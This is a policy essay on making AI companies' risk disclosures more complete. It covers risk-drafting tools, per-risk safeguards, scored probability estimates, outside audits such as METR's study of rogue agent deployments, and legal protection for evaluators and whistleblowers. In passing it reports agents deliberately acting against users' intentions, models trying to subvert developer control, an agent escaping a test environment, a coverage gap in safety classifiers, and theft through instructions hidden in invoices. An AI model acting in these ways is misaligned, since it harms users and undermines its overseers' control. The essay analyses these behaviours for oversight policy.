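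Climate reporting already works in a similar way. Companies report their own emissions separately from those of their suppliers and customers, and the international standard refers them to guidance for their sector. But emissions can be compared across companies in tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the Delphi ratings that would decide an AI company's list are opinions that somebody would have to update as the technology changed.

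### Prompts from past incidents

Some developers leave the risk section of a model card blank because they don't know what to put in it. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that drafts the section for them. The tool searches 2,672 model cards with unique risk sections and 649 reports of real incidents, then uses a language model to arrange the relevant risks by use, with possible mitigations. It can give different warnings for similar models, such as an image generator trained on pornography and one trained on safe images.

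Rao and colleagues based the design of RiskRAG on eight papers and sessions with 16 developers. They then asked 50 developers to make the case for using a model in hiring, and 74 per cent preferred the RiskRAG report to an ordinary model card for the task. In a second study, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two models for work in the media. Participants gave better arguments for their choices and decided more cautiously when they had RiskRAG reports.

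These results are encouraging, especially because many participants weren't technical specialists. They show that people found the reports useful, but not that the reports covered the risks in the right proportions. The tool addresses a lack of effort and imagination, so it would do little about a company that knew of a hazard and preferred not to mention it.

RiskRAG may also reproduce the skew in its sources, since model cards and incident databases both neglect slow harms. Drawing on expert lists as well as past incidents would help fill that gap. A developer could also avoid further warnings by describing only harmless uses, or accept the draft without reading it. A rule could require developers to record which suggestions they deleted and why.

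### A safeguard beside every risk

Saeri and colleagues want reporting frameworks to require companies to link each risk to the safeguards against it, which companies rarely do. The 2026 Hiroshima questions still don't cover this link. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they apply mitigations after assessing catastrophic risks, but this is much weaker than requiring them to list the safeguards for each risk.

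Requiring staff to name the safeguard behind a "low" rating addresses overconfidence in particular, because they and their readers may notice that the safeguard is weak. But the date of its last check and the share of use it covers matter as much as its name. For example, if a filter blocks 95 per cent of the dangerous requests it checks but covers only 90 per cent of traffic, it blocks 85.5 per cent of them overall, and 14.5 per cent get through instead of 5. A requirement to report coverage wouldn't by itself have revealed the gap in Anthropic's classifiers, but it would have given someone a reason to look for it.

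This rule could make the skew worse if it is written carelessly. A developer that can list filters and test results for prompt injection, but has little to list for job losses, might leave job losses out. The form should therefore accept "none" as an answer, and the company should have to keep the risk on its list. Companies could also write "continuous monitoring" beside every risk, so each safeguard needs some evidence that it reduces that particular risk.

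### Estimates for hazards without a test

A developer can estimate a hazard that it can't test, as the Delphi panel did for the concentration of power. A rule could require developers to estimate the probability and severity of every risk on the list, give a range for each estimate, and briefly explain where the figures came from. The lack of a benchmark would then no longer be a reason to leave a hazard out, and readers wouldn't have to guess what "low" means.

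The obvious objection is that companies would make the numbers up. One remedy is to score their forecasts afterwards. With the Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, the penalty is the squared difference between the published probability and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a company believes that the probability is p but publishes q. The penalty it expects is:

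p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The company can't change the second term, so it minimises its expected penalty by making the first zero, which means publishing the probability it believes. If it thinks a common fault has a 50 per cent chance of appearing and publishes 10 per cent, it adds 0.16 to its expected penalty.

This incentive almost vanishes for catastrophes. A company that believes the chance is 1 per cent but publishes 0.1 per cent adds only 0.000081, about 2,000 times less, even though it has understated the danger tenfold. Regulators could still score the same staff on common faults, but a good record on short-term questions would only modestly support a company's figures on catastrophe.

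Companies could also publish ranges so wide that they can't be wrong. It would help to require a central estimate and an explanation of what would change it. Lawyers may resist any number, because a plaintiff could quote it in court. SB 53 offers some protection, since its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts statements made in good faith that are reasonable in the circumstances. That exemption doesn't cover lawsuits under other laws. The ban also applies only to statements, so unless the law requires an estimate, publishing none remains safer than publishing a bad one.

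### A sample disclosure before and after

Suppose a small company sells an AI agent that does bookkeeping, built on another developer's model. Its disclosure reads:

> In testing, our agent refused 99.8 per cent of harmful requests. It may occasionally make mistakes. We have robust safeguards and consider the overall risk low.

Below is the same disclosure with a fixed list, a safeguard for each risk, and estimates for the next year. All the figures are invented, and a real list would be longer.

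| Risk | Assessed? | Safeguard and evidence | Chance | Harm if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive replies | Yes | Filter; stopped 998 of 1,000 harmful requests in May | 90–99% | Under $10,000 |
| Theft through instructions hidden in invoices | Yes | Staff approve payments above $1,000; no check on smaller ones | 5–20% | $50,000–$2 million |
| Fewer jobs for bookkeepers | Yes, from a survey of 200 customers; no test exists | None | 30–80% | 1,000–4,000 jobs, or $50–200 million in yearly wages |
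| Help with biological weapons | No; the model developer's system card covers it | – | – | – |
| Concentration of power | No; the company has not looked | – | – | – |

The first version gives a figure only for harmful requests, and the phrase "robust safeguards" obscures the fact that nothing checks small payments. In the second, the hazard with the best test result is the least serious. The ranges are wide, but they are enough to rank job losses above theft. The expected loss from theft is at most 20 per cent of $2 million, or $400,000, while the expected loss of wages is at least 30 per cent of $50 million, or $15 million, which is more than 37 times as much.

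The company could fairly object that some bookkeepers would find other work and that its customers would save money. It could add both points to the table for readers to debate. Readers should also be wary of the survey, because customers may not want to admit that they plan to cut jobs. The row on concentration of power shows that when a company has done no work on a subject, a fixed list can do little more than tell readers so.

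### What happened when Britain required emissions reports

Better reports are useful only if someone acts on them, and climate reporting is the most encouraging precedent. Companies at first disclosed their emissions voluntarily and inconsistently. Researchers collected the reports and identified the gaps, and in 2017 an international task force recommended a common format, which later became part of mandatory standards. Saeri and colleagues cite a 2021 study which found that after the United Kingdom made listed companies publish emissions in their annual reports, those companies cut their emissions by about 8 per cent relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe.

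The result matters here because a disclosure rule apparently changed what companies did about climate change, an extremely diffuse hazard. No one can trace a flood to one company's emissions. The comparison with European companies makes it less likely that a general trend, such as cheaper renewable energy, explains the whole fall.

AI risks differ from emissions in ways that could weaken the effect. Companies can measure emissions in tonnes and compare this year's total with last year's. They have no such unit for dependence on chatbots or the concentration of power, so a manager can't set a target to cut either by 8 per cent. A company can also reduce its emissions by using less fuel, which saves money, whereas a developer might have to give up sales to reduce job losses. Finally, the British rule required companies to report a number. A rule that required only a paragraph about each risk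 might improve what developers write without reducing the risks.

Among AI hazards, the precedent should apply best to energy use, because developers already have methods for measuring it. For job losses, a regulator would first have to decide what to count and then get the figures from the developers' customers.

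## Outside assessment, audits and access to evidence

A rule can make a developer address every hazard on a list, but the developer still chooses the evidence and writes the answers. Outside assessors could do part of that work. How much they improve the disclosures depends on who picks them, who pays them, what they can see and what they may publish.

### Four companies in one report

The most ambitious outside assessment so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission.

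The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and asked which non-public details it could disclose. It then wrote the public report, which is more than 300 pages long according to Neal & Leroy, a law firm that advised on the project.

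METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes periodic assessment of a whole company as much more promising for misalignment than the usual assessment of one model at its release. Periodic assessment would also suit diffuse hazards. A company's effect on jobs, for example, builds up across all its models, so no single release is the obvious time to measure it. But METR has used periodic assessment only for loss of control.

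METR documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some came from system cards and METR's own tests, but companies had reported others privately, so access to private evidence helped METR compile the list. METR still had to rely on the companies to describe much of their internal practice accurately.

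The companies could not veto the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor changes in response. However, they could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. Several details that supported the report's main claims were removed without a note. The conclusions did not change, but readers had less evidence to check them.

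METR acknowledges that, because its work depends on good relations with the companies, it avoided inviting comparisons between them and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. That is reasonable if METR cut equally weak favourable claims just as readily, but otherwise the companies would look slightly safer than the evidence warranted.

The pilot's weakest feature was that any company could withdraw before approving the use of its information, and METR would not have told readers. Suppose five companies take part in such a study and have 2, 3, 3, 4 and 13 serious incidents. If the company with 13 withdraws, the average falls from 5 to 3, and nobody outside knows why. METR offered this right to get companies to join a pilot with no precedent, and stricter terms might have attracted none. A later assessment could keep the right to withdraw but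 name every company that started.

### Cotra's case for publishing evidence

Outsiders can check what a company claims or gather evidence of their own. In the September 2026 essay on transparent evidence, Cotra argues that producing and publishing evidence about loss of control is more urgent than checking claims. Nobody can verify a claim too vague to be wrong, and Cotra thinks most company claims about this risk are that vague. No company's public claims cover all the important questions either, so an auditor who confirmed them would establish very little.

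Cotra wants investigators to work more like scientists, by forming hypotheses, finding creative ways to test them and publishing as much of the evidence as they can. Companies could then learn from one another's safety work, which they find hard to share privately for legal and social reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain than company staff from moving fast, could join the debate. Readers could also judge the assessors, so a company would benefit less from hiring a friendly one.

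Some of the companies' claims, such as a rating of "very low", are too vague to verify, but others are specific enough to test. An auditor who sampled the traffic that Anthropic's classifiers were supposed to check might have found the eleven-month gap in their coverage, without anyone having to publish evidence.

Trade secrecy is the biggest obstacle to companies learning from one another. A rival needs practical detail to copy a safety method, and the same detail may reveal how a company trains its models. The redactions in METR's study of Anthropic's research pace are an example of this secrecy. Cotra accepts that perfect transparency is impossible. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR published an account of its methods but withheld its prompts and code.

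Security concerns also limit what a company can publish. It can publish details of a flaw in its monitoring once it has fixed the flaw, but a working method for making a weapon remains dangerous however long the company waits. When evidence must stay secret for this reason, a second assessor could examine it and state publicly whether they agreed with the first. This would give readers some check on the first assessor, although other companies and most scientists would learn little.

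Cotra's argument may be even stronger for diffuse hazards, because there is less reason for secrecy. Figures on how people in each occupation use a model would not help anyone build a weapon and would reveal little about how the model was trained. Many economists outside the companies would also know how to analyse them. A developer might worry about exposing its customers' plans, but it could reduce that risk by combining figures from many firms.

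Cotra has worked on METR's investigations and so has a stake in the demand for more of them, but publishing the evidence would also make METR's own mistakes easier to find.

### The dispute over evaluators' publications

In September 2026, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

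The companies feared that evaluators working on their premises would take secrets to competitors. The two sides discussed having company staff watch the evaluators and banning evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. Another person told Reuters that the information that companies most want to protect can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.

Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that OpenAI and Anthropic still wanted strict control over evaluators' publications on 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decided their own methods, findings and publications. With new evaluators, it kept the right to review and approve reports while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI denied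 wanting to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed confidential details and let evaluators say when the cuts were large.

Anthropic's exception for newcomers could matter a good deal for diffuse hazards. The established evaluators mostly study dangerous capabilities and misalignment, so the first labour economist or psychologist to assess the company would probably count as a newcomer.

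Companies can influence a report without removing its findings. METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report after comments from OpenAI, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026). The two organisations said they had left out nothing relevant to their conclusions, apart from exclusions they had identified. That is reassuring about the facts, but emphasis also affects which dangers readers remember.

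In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo agreed to send six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert their developer's control. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to discuss the limits of its work as an essential part of the pilot.

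That right addresses the problem in Dye's model, where a company can hide a bad result because readers don't know whether it looked for one. If Apollo reports that it examined a question and that OpenAI removed the evidence, readers know the evidence existed.

Another of the terms could preserve some of the skew towards measurable hazards. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can check records of a model's misbehaviour, but employees' accounts may be the only evidence of pressure on staff to rush a release or avoid studying an awkward subject. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

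Within three weeks of the announcement, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits might prevent Apollo from determining whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect such behaviour. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access in September and that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of that. Mowshowitz agreed with the researchers but thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners and deserved some credit for taking a voluntary step.

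### When the audited company pays

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards from inside Anthropic. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly. It thinks the money should come from a common pool or a government, but neither kind of funding exists yet.

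The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year trial with 473 factories. They randomly assigned about half to a new system and left the rest under the old one.

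| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee | Negotiated with the plant | Fixed, with a bonus for accuracy in the second year |
| Repeat measurements | Not part of the system | A second team repeated a random sample |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements found that 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants responded by polluting less, and the dirtiest made the largest cuts. The new system changed several things at once, so the trial gives much better evidence for the whole package than for any one part.

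Repeating an auditor's measurements deters false reports only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a false report earns an auditor g in future business, the regulator repeats a share b of the measurements, and an auditor who is caught loses L. The auditor profits from lying if g is greater than b × L. If g is $10 million and the regulator repeats one measurement in five, the penalty has to exceed $50 million. An auditor with hundreds of clients has that much future business to lose, but one that depends on a single AI company may not.

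For AI, the trial suggests that developers should pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to revenue, and that someone else should assign the assessors. With so few developers and qualified assessors, a purely random draw would sometimes match a company with its own business partner. The organiser could first exclude assessors with commercial ties to the developer, which would rule out Accenture for Anthropic, and then draw from the rest.

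Assessors paid from a common fund would still depend on companies in other ways. Companies have given METR access and free use of their models, and METR attributes its caution in the *Frontier Risk Report* to the need for working relationships. An assessor with a guaranteed income still can't do its work if a company denies it access, so the law would have to guarantee access as well as payment.

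Pollution is also easier to audit than AI. In Gujarat a second team could measure the same chimney, but two honest assessors can disagree about whether Anthropic has doubled its pace of research. A regulator should therefore penalise assessors for getting checkable facts wrong, such as how many employees answered a survey, and leave differences of judgement to public debate.

### The first audit mandates

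Illinois will be the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The governor signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026, and the audits start in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

The federal timetable is much faster but voluntary. In September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments agreed with President Trump. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may hire auditors a month before the standards are final. *Контроль публикаций отчетов о рисках ИИ OpenAI и Anthropic*, a Russian-language news report, notes that the accord calls for independent checks but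 gives no clear instructions for carrying them out.

An audit of internal controls might not correct a skew towards minor, controllable hazards. If the auditor checks only whether a company followed its own procedures, and those procedures ignore job losses, the company can pass without mentioning them. The Illinois audits would have the same weakness if auditors only compared a developer's conduct with its safety framework.

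The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in Congress, would create licensed Independent Verification Organizations to assess developers. A commentary in Fortune (2026) compares them to the institutions that check aircraft, medicines and company accounts. Licensing would let the government remove an assessor that was careless or too deferential to developers, which a voluntary agreement does not. It would do less to protect assessors from client pressure if developers could still choose among the licensed organisations and pay them directly.

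### Protecting people who report problems

Lawmakers can also make candour less risky. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to the space agency NASA, which removes names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator will usually waive the penalty if a pilot broke a rule unintentionally and reported it within ten days, but accidents and crimes don't qualify.

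A similar safe harbour for AI could cover near misses, such as an agent that escapes a test environment but harms nobody. In Verrecchia's model, this protection would lower the cost of publishing, so fewer developers would stay silent. It should apply only to prompt reports and not stop injured people from suing, or a company could avoid liability by reporting an incident. Reports would be hard to anonymise, because so few companies build frontier models that the details would often identify the developer.

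Outside researchers also need protection, especially if they study hazards that no company has asked them to examine. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts for testing models in good faith. A psychologist could then pose as a lonely teenager to study a chatbot without losing access halfway through. In 2026, more than 200 researchers signed an open letter asking for similar protection for evaluators, along with independence and wide access to models.

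Whistleblowers could provide the missing evidence on why companies leave hazards out of their disclosures. Often only an employee knows that a company had a usable result and chose not to publish it. California's SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger of catastrophe or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

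Those protections have much the same gap as the disclosure rules. Suppose an economist at an AI company finds that its products are eliminating thousands of jobs, and managers keep the study private. SB 53 probably doesn't cover the economist, and the job losses aren't a catastrophe as the law defines it. California also protects workers who report illegal conduct in general, but leaving job losses out of a system card is legal. A broader law could protect anyone who reveals that a company's public account of a risk contradicts its own evidence. It could also cover outside assessors, who may otherwise have only the rights in their contracts.

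### Whether outsiders inherit the skew

Independent assessors may reproduce the developer's view of what matters. If a developer's test misses 30 per cent of a model's faults and an outsider runs the same test, both will miss the same 30 per cent. If the outsider instead uses an unrelated test that also misses 30 per cent, the two tests together miss only 9 per cent (0.3 × 0.3). A second assessment is therefore much more useful when it uses a different method.

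Outside assessors sometimes discount the usual tests. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR gave little weight to benchmarks of models' tendency to misbehave or to staged demonstrations of misalignment, and looked closely at real incidents. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the scope and quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Such a review could reveal that OpenAI's tests for deception or manipulation are too narrow.

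Outsiders find it much harder to examine subjects the company has not chosen. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long autonomous tasks, scheming and deception, laboratory planning, and offensive hacking. Testers could use their own methods, but those subjects are all close to the catastrophic dangers that developers already track. In the 2026 pilot, METR can set its own priorities only within one large training run. The four groups in that pilot mostly study misalignment, and none has a brief to examine jobs, energy use or the concentration of power.

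More assessment on these terms would probably make disclosures about catastrophe more reliable. It could also widen the gap in coverage, because each new investigation of misaligned AI adds evidence on a subject that leading developers already cover at length.

To avoid this, an assessor could write its own list of hazards before seeing the company's and publish the differences. A common fund could also reserve part of its budget, perhaps a fifth, for hazards that the company did not propose, and hire economists and psychologists as well as AI safety specialists. The published report should record any request for data that the company refused, for example if a psychologist asked OpenAI for figures on teenagers' dependence on ChatGPT and OpenAI said no.
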